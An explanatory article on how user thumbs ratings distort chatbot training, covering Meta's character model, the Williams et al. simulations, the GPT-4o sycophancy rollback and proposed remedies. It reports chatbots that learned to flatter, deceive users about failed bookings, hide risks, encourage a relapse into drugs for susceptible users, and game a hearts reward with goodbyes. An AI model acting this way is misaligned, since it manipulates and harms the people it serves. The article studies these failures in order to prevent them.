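Their report doesn't isolate thumbs ratings as the cause. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons, with models of user behaviour in a supporting role, and Nie and colleagues don't say how much each contributed to version 12. But they cite its failure, along with the biases they found in thumbs models, as a reason for keeping those models out of reinforcement learning. The thumbs-up model probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it seems to have made mistakes similar to the main reward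 model's. In a small study, its scores tended to rise from version 7 to version 12 and broadly agreed with those of the main reward model.

Emoji use also jumped in versions 11 and 12. The team judged version 12's emojis excessive and reduced them in later versions. But version 11 did very well in its A/B test, so emojis alone are unlikely to explain the failure.

A habit can also grow when the reward can't favour it. Emoji use grew this way when the chatbot copied emojis from earlier turns in its training prompts. Nie and colleagues describe the same problem with stock phrases, with "OMG" appearing in 4.14% of responses, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%.

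This can amplify the biases in a second way. If ratings make one version of the model more effusive, its conversations become training prompts for the next version, which copies the tone and may get more thumbs-ups for it. Removing the bias from the reward model would only partly stop this loop.

### Learning which users to flatter

So far the bonus $b$ has been the same for everyone, but users differ, and a chatbot can often tell them apart by what they write. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a few users reward harmful answers.

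They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, whose parts other language models played. After each round, the chatbot learned to write more responses like those with a thumbs-up and fewer like those with a thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues built four settings in which they expected ratings to go wrong:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
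|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant short-term result from taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

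The model had already had safety training and began with mostly acceptable behaviour, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The prompt described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained chatbot encouraged these users and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else. It did the same when the prompt didn't directly describe the users as gullible, so it could use other clues.

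Such a small group matters partly because the formula applies to each prompt separately. If the prompt reveals that a user is susceptible, the other 98% of users don't reduce the bonus. With a $b/\beta$ of 3, the odds of encouragement rise twentyfold for susceptible users. If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, and the others were indifferent to encouragement, the average bonus would be only 2% as large and the odds would rise by about 6%. If the others disliked encouragement, it would become rarer for everyone. A chatbot that can tell users apart may therefore be more dangerous to a minority than one that treats everyone alike.

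Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better but sometimes had unwanted effects. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to steer people away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting.

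Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, scores were the same as before training, because these tests rarely include the kind of user who triggers the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues studied only simulated users, which they designed to give bad feedback, and they call the setting on risky choices unrealistic. The results show what models can learn from such ratings but don't measure how many people give them. The models are also old and small, although training Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters produced similar harm.

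Later work with real data supports parts of the argument. Han and colleagues showed that training a chatbot on real reactions can teach it to exploit them, and Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations with Claude received high ratings. Neither group tested for the most worrying result in the simulations, in which chatbots trained on ratings treated susceptible people differently.

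### The GPT-4o update: what changed in training

The best-known case involving real thumbs ratings began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential.

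OpenAI had built the update by combining many adjustments it had tested separately, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. One adjustment added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because such feedback can favour agreeable responses.

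A new reward can have this effect even if the total reward still discourages flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 2 points below a plain one, while the thumbs reward scores it 3 points above, and $\beta$ is 1:

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs reward | Total bonus for flattery | Odds of flattery multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −2.0 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 30% | −0.5 | 0.61 |
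| 50% | 50% | +0.5 | 1.65 |

With a 30% weight on thumbs ratings, training still makes flattery less common than in the starting model. But the odds of flattery are about 4.5 times as high as they would have been with the primary reward alone. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so these numbers are hypothetical.

The post-mortem attributes the problem to a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. This can happen because the bonuses in the formula add up, so their effects on the odds multiply. If flattery starts at 2% of replies and each of three changes doubles the odds, any one of them raises it to about 4%, which a tester might not notice. All three together raise it to 14%.

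Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. OpenAI said in its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that teams investigating the update found that it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The post-mortem adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The effect of memory matters in light of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, because memory gives a chatbot more information about each user.

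Lambert, writing from outside OpenAI, thinks the company probably trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and then optimised against it too hard. He argues that when several rewards compete, training improves whichever is easiest to raise. His explanation fits what OpenAI disclosed. Comparing the update with the same update trained without the thumbs reward would settle the matter, but OpenAI didn't release that comparison.

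### The GPT-4o update: why OpenAI released it

A biased reward produced a sycophantic candidate model, but OpenAI still had to choose it for release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions and narrowed them down to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return each day.

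Members of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. OpenAI's post-mortem says some expert testers had reported this, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in the new version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results.

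OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour told models not to be sycophantic, but its release checks did not test for sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also criticises this gap. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI went ahead with the release because its numbers were good, despite a vague complaint, and later called that decision wrong.

The A/B test was a weak check because it shared a bias with the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings, then judged it by thumbs ratings, users' preferences between responses, and how much they used it. Flattery can raise all of these, so a good result showed that the training had worked as intended but not that OpenAI had chosen the right goal.

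Choosing among model versions by their ratings is also a form of best-of-N selection, applied to whole models instead of replies. Suppose a company tests five candidates whose quality and flattery vary independently and affect ratings equally. On average, the candidate with the best ratings will be about 0.8 standard deviations above a typical one in both quality and flattery. If flattery affects ratings twice as much as quality does, the winner will be only about 0.5 standard deviations above in quality, but 1.0 above in flattery. Selection by ratings can therefore favour flattery even if no candidate was trained on ratings.

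The two errors needed different remedies. Removing the thumbs reward might have kept OpenAI from producing such a sycophantic candidate, but its release process would still have been unable to detect one. OpenAI could have trained HH as an experiment and never released it if it had had a good test for sycophancy.

A company can choose the version of a model that retains the most users even if the researchers who trained it never considered retention. Lambert rejects the idea that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, and says that people who train model behaviour at leading companies aren't thinking about user retention. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team by April 2025.

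### Rollback and aftermath

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and complaints began immediately. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

Neither the people who complained nor those who press thumbs-up are a random sample of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's most vocal users. A/B testers had liked the same version, perhaps because a few pleasant replies are easier to enjoy than constant praise, or because those who disliked it said nothing. The complaints were useful more because users said what was wrong than because there were many of them. A thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong.

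The rollback also didn't end the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, which was one of the updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The thumbs reward was added in April, after GG, so it can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy that spring. Ratings may still have contributed to GG's sycophancy, since OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models.

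A company that fixes its reward model can still face pressure to please users when it chooses what to release. OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message was linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

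PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, says that OpenAI is putting more emphasis on ChatGPT disagreeing with users when there is good reason to. In March 2026, Nie and colleagues wrote that how to use thumbs ratings and other user reactions well in reinforcement learning is an open research question.

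## Ways to correct or limit the use of ratings

Inverse-probability weighting adjusts ratings for who gives them, length controls adjust for answer length, and stratification and time-weighting adjust for shifts across tasks and months. Each corrects only one distortion. A company can reduce several at once by giving ratings less influence, changing what people compare or when they rate, or looking for other evidence that an answer worked.

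### Giving ratings less influence

The simplest remedy is to give the thumbs reward a small weight in training. This weakens the effect of every bias in the ratings, including those the company hasn't identified, but it also weakens the effect of whatever the ratings get right. Suppose training at full weight would multiply both the odds of flattery and the odds of working code by 20. At a tenth of the weight, both odds would rise by only about 35%. The smaller gain in working code matters little if another reward already favours it, but a lot if ratings were the company's only evidence that the code worked.

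In Meta's heart experiment, the heavier weight on hearts reduced helpfulness more and led to the strangest goodbyes. Han and colleagues consider the lighter weight, 0.1, a healthy balance and found that trying a few weights was an effective way to limit reward hacking. But even at 0.1 the chatbot said "bye" much more often, so the lighter weight reduced the bias but did not remove it. Training each version also took 256 specialised chips a day or two, which limits how many weights a company can try.

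Han and colleagues also proposed a floor, under which the heart score would count only if the helpfulness score was high enough. Suppose a user types gibberish and the chatbot considers three replies (the scores are hypothetical):

| Reply | Helpfulness | Hearts | Plain sum | Sum with a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I didn't understand that." | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| "Happy to help! What's on your mind?" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
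| "Bye! Take care!" | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

The goodbye scores higher than the friendly question under the plain sum, but with the floor it loses its heart score and the question scores higher. Han and colleagues expect that a floor would still allow a goodbye when the user is leaving, but they left testing this to future work.

A single floor on the preference model's score would work badly because Meta's model gave longer conversations systematically lower scores. The same floor could block good replies in long conversations and allow poor ones in short conversations. The company could instead require each reply to score at least as well as the starting model's typical reply to the same prompt. Even then, a floor can't remove a bias that both rewards share. If annotators, like users, prefer long, confident answers, those answers will easily meet the floor and also receive a high thumbs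 reward.

Meta's character team used its thumbs model only to help rank candidate replies for the training set, which limits how much the model's biases can affect any one round of training. The team combined it with a model that predicts whether the user will write again within ten minutes. Their biases may partly offset each other, because the thumbs model favours goodbyes and the second model favours replies that keep the user talking. But a user may also write again because the first answer failed.

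Nie and colleagues report that this approach prevents over-optimisation by keeping reward-model win rates below 70%. Engagement rose again after version 12, but the team had also changed its annotation guidelines and data mix and set a lower limit on win rates. They don't report an A/B test that isolates the effect of the thumbs model. Small biases can also build up over repeated rounds because the team rebuilds the training set for each new version.

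### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A company can show a user two answers to one prompt and ask which is better. The conversation's contribution, $m(h)$, is the same for both answers, so the comparison cancels the effects of mood, the task and the point reached in the conversation. Differences in length, confidence and flattery still affect the choice. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 for quality, while a flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.8 for flattery. The flattering answer leads by 0.3 and wins about 57% of votes, regardless of the voters' mood.

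Mood cancels out completely only if it shifts both scores equally. For example, mood still affects the vote if cheerful people enjoy jokes and gloomy people dislike them.

Showing answers side by side also affects how people read them. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked where people looked and found that they read the left answer faster than the right one. A company can randomise the sides so that neither model benefits, but users still have to read twice as much.

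A single vote is also noisy. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair and tested a reward model before and after training on such judgements. Its agreement with one randomly chosen annotator rose only from 59.0% to 60.2%, but on pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. A company that tests a reward model on single votes could miss a real improvement. Single votes were still good enough for training a reward model, at least one that judged how engaging a reply was.

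If showing two answers is impractical, the company can estimate $m(h)$ separately by training one model to predict the rating from the conversation alone, then a second to predict the difference between the actual rating and that prediction. For example, suppose 90% of rated role-play answers and 60% of rated debugging answers get a thumbs-up. Exclamation marks appear in 80% of the role-play answers and 10% of the debugging answers, but don't affect anyone's rating. If the two tasks are equally common, answers with exclamation marks have a positivity rate of 87%, compared with 65% for the rest. Subtracting 90% from every role-play rating and 60% from every debugging rating removes this gap.

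This method can remove some real quality. If role-play answers are usually warm and users benefit from the warmth, the first model will attribute part of that benefit to role-play itself. The method also can't subtract the effect of a mood that doesn't show in the text.

The subtraction has to happen while the company trains the thumbs model. Some reinforcement learning methods, including the one Meta's character team adopted, compare each reply's score with the average for other replies to the same prompt. That removes $m(h)$ from the reward, but a thumbs model that has already learned to overrate replies with exclamation marks will still do so. Meta's switch to this method raised the number of people who engaged by 1.52%, but the main reward came from annotators, so the result doesn't show whether subtraction corrects thumbs ratings.

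### Asking again once the outcome is known

A rating given right after an answer is partly a prediction. Someone who has just read a chatbot's advice on which television to buy expects the television to suit them, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback works better when it comes after the outcome.

In one study, researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the customer. One chatbot learned from the customer's judgement at the end of the conversation, and the other from a judgement made after the customer had chosen a product and found out whether it met their needs.

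The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and could ask about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. Everyone rated the service from 1 to 5, then rated it again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

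| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option. On average, people advised by the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing, yet their immediate ratings were about the same as everyone else's. An A/B test based on those ratings would have given no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

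The outcomes used in training were simulated, and the simulation could be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can still work, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. This holds only if the company keeps the chatbot's claims out of the simulator's input.

The hindsight chatbot also improved on tests outside shopping. It scored 0.50 on a hallucination test, where higher is better, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate feedback. It improved much less on a sycophancy test.

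Hindsight directly addresses the problem of confident answers that users can't check in time. It helps with flattery only when the outcome reveals the flattery. A shopper can learn that a screen isn't 8K, but someone who left their partner with a chatbot's encouragement can't see how staying would have turned out. Good advice can also end badly through bad luck. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may fail when consequences unfold over many stages.

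A company could instead ask real users a week later whether the advice had worked. If it chose the users at random and nearly all of them replied, it would also avoid most of the bias that arises because only some users choose to rate responses. In practice, many wouldn't reply, and those who regretted the advice might have stopped using the product.

### Learning from what users do next

A user's next message can show what they thought of an answer, even if they never press a button. *Reading Between the Lines* tested this on Google's coding assistant, using a language model to label each user message after the first as positive, negative or neutral. The method applied to about 67% of conversations, since the rest had only one user message. It found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the thumbs buttons recorded.

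The labels matched human judgement in 75% of sampled messages. Agreement was highest for negative messages (85%) and lowest for positive ones (69%). Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a non-neutral label, but the ratings and labels were significantly associated.

Using a model to label reactions in users' messages greatly reduces the shortage of ratings but introduces its own distortions. Negative reactions were about seven times as common as positive ones, perhaps because people need to write again when an answer fails but not when it works. The model also misclassified pasted error logs as anger, so the researchers had to separate the user's own words from the log. The method does little to correct for users' moods or unjustified confidence, since a stressed programmer may sound unhappy about a good answer and a contented one may praise code with a hidden bug.

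The content of a follow-up message can be more useful than its tone, because a user who writes "add the sources" has said how to improve the answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of user messages refined a request or gave feedback on an earlier answer, while 1.25% expressed praise. The researchers had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answers using the feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. Both answers in each pair respond to the same prompt, so differences in mood and task between conversations don't bias the comparison.

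The gain depended heavily on filtering. Training raised the chatbot's win rate in an AI judge's comparisons by 2.5 points without a filter and by 23.4 points with one. The filter dropped rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Any bias in that reward model can therefore affect which of the users' corrections the chatbot learns from.

Feedback can also improve reasoning. Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution looked wrong, without giving the right answer. Training on these exchanges raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Real users would sometimes object to correct steps, so the gain from their feedback could be smaller.

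Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are more doubtful about using follow-up messages as feedback. Their automatic detector found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Some users also praised a chatbot for harmful answers it should have refused to give. On short, simple questions, models trained on rewrites that used the feedback did better than models trained on fresh answers in three of four comparisons and almost the same in the fourth. On longer, harder questions, they did worse in all four.

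Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results partly reflect a fault in the AI judges. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them with or without simulated user feedback, then repeated the test with feedback from real conversations. The last column of the table covers only cases where the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem and the other hadn't:

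| Feedback and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | AI judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Simulated, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

With real feedback and the larger model, the judge chose the fixed answer only about a third of the time. The figures for real feedback are less reliable than those for planted errors, because human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether an answer had fixed the problem. But a judge still missed many real corrections when the errors were planted. Companies that replace thumbs ratings with an AI judge may therefore lose information that only users have.

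Not all feedback should change answers for everyone. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has added a personal requirement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter classified only 48% of the real feedback as feedback that should apply to all future users who ask the same question.

Mouse and eye movements can help predict which answer a user prefers without the user writing a message. Chang and colleagues recorded both while 59 paid workers compared pairs of answers. A model that used these movements predicted the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models that read only the text and 50% for guessing. The 64% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the most useful features from all of the data, including the test data. Without that selection, the accuracy was 61%.

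The movements mostly show how long and how far someone read. Mouse data worked better for long answers, where people had to scroll, than for short ones. In ordinary use, someone may linger on an answer because it is interesting or confusing. The webcam data were noisy, and collecting either kind of data without clear consent would invade users' privacy. Even a perfect prediction would only identify which answer the user preferred, including any preference for flattery.

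### Using ratings to find failures

OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem on the GPT-4o update that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find faults without treating them as a score. If 2% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, a fault that spoils 5,000 answers will produce about 100 reports. That is plenty to reveal the fault, even though the reports would give a badly distorted picture of the chatbot's overall quality.

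Someone has to read the conversations that received a thumbs-down, because the rating may follow a bug, a correct refusal or a true answer the user disliked. Training the model on the rating would discourage all three, whereas an investigator can fix the bug without changing the other two behaviors. The company can then search unrated conversations for the same bug to see how common it is, and keep some examples to test later versions. It shouldn't judge the fix by whether thumbs-downs become rarer, because making the chatbot more apologetic could also reduce them.

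*Reading Between the Lines* similarly recommends using sentiment in follow-up messages to decide which conversations to investigate. Length can also help, since conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones.

Reports of dissatisfaction will miss failures that users enjoy, so a company also needs to read a random sample of unrated answers and some with a thumbs-up. It also needs separate behaviour tests that can block a release. One test could give the chatbot each side of the same conflict and count how often it tells each person they were right. Another could add a user's mistaken belief to a factual question. The tests should include vulnerable users, because in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, standard tests missed harm that affected only a small group. The company should set the pass mark before it sees the A/B results,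 when it has less reason to excuse a popular model.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, block a release even if the evidence is only qualitative. The company also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Volunteers may be more enthusiastic or more critical than ordinary users, which would give their reactions their own selection bias. The post-mortem describes these plans but gives no evidence of how well they work.

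### Do corrections overrule users?

Someone has to decide that a preference is a bias before correcting it. If people keep rewarding warm, encouraging answers, a company that gives those ratings less weight may be replacing its users' judgement with its own. Han and colleagues make a version of this argument when they object to relying on annotators. The AI judges' rejection of answers that users had helped to fix strengthens this objection, since a company can be wrong about what its users need.

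OpenAI says that user feedback is critical to its decisions but that it is responsible for interpreting that feedback correctly. This is true, but it doesn't explain what a correct interpretation would be. The shopping experiment suggests giving more weight to ratings made after users know the outcome. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback lowered their average rating from 3.74 to 2.65 once they knew what they had bought. A company that trusted the later rating more would be following its users' better-informed judgement. Subtracting the effect of mood or topic wouldn't overrule users either, because they weren't trying to rate those things.

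Using raw ratings also overrides some users' preferences. Most people never rate a response, and a chatbot trained on the ratings of those who do will give everyone else the style of answer that raters prefer.

The objection is stronger against floors and behaviour tests, which do impose the company's standards. Those standards are easiest to justify for accuracy and safety, where users may not be able to see the problem. They are harder to justify for tone and length, so the company can let users choose a warmer or briefer style, while still testing that a chatbot set to be warm will tell users when they are wrong.
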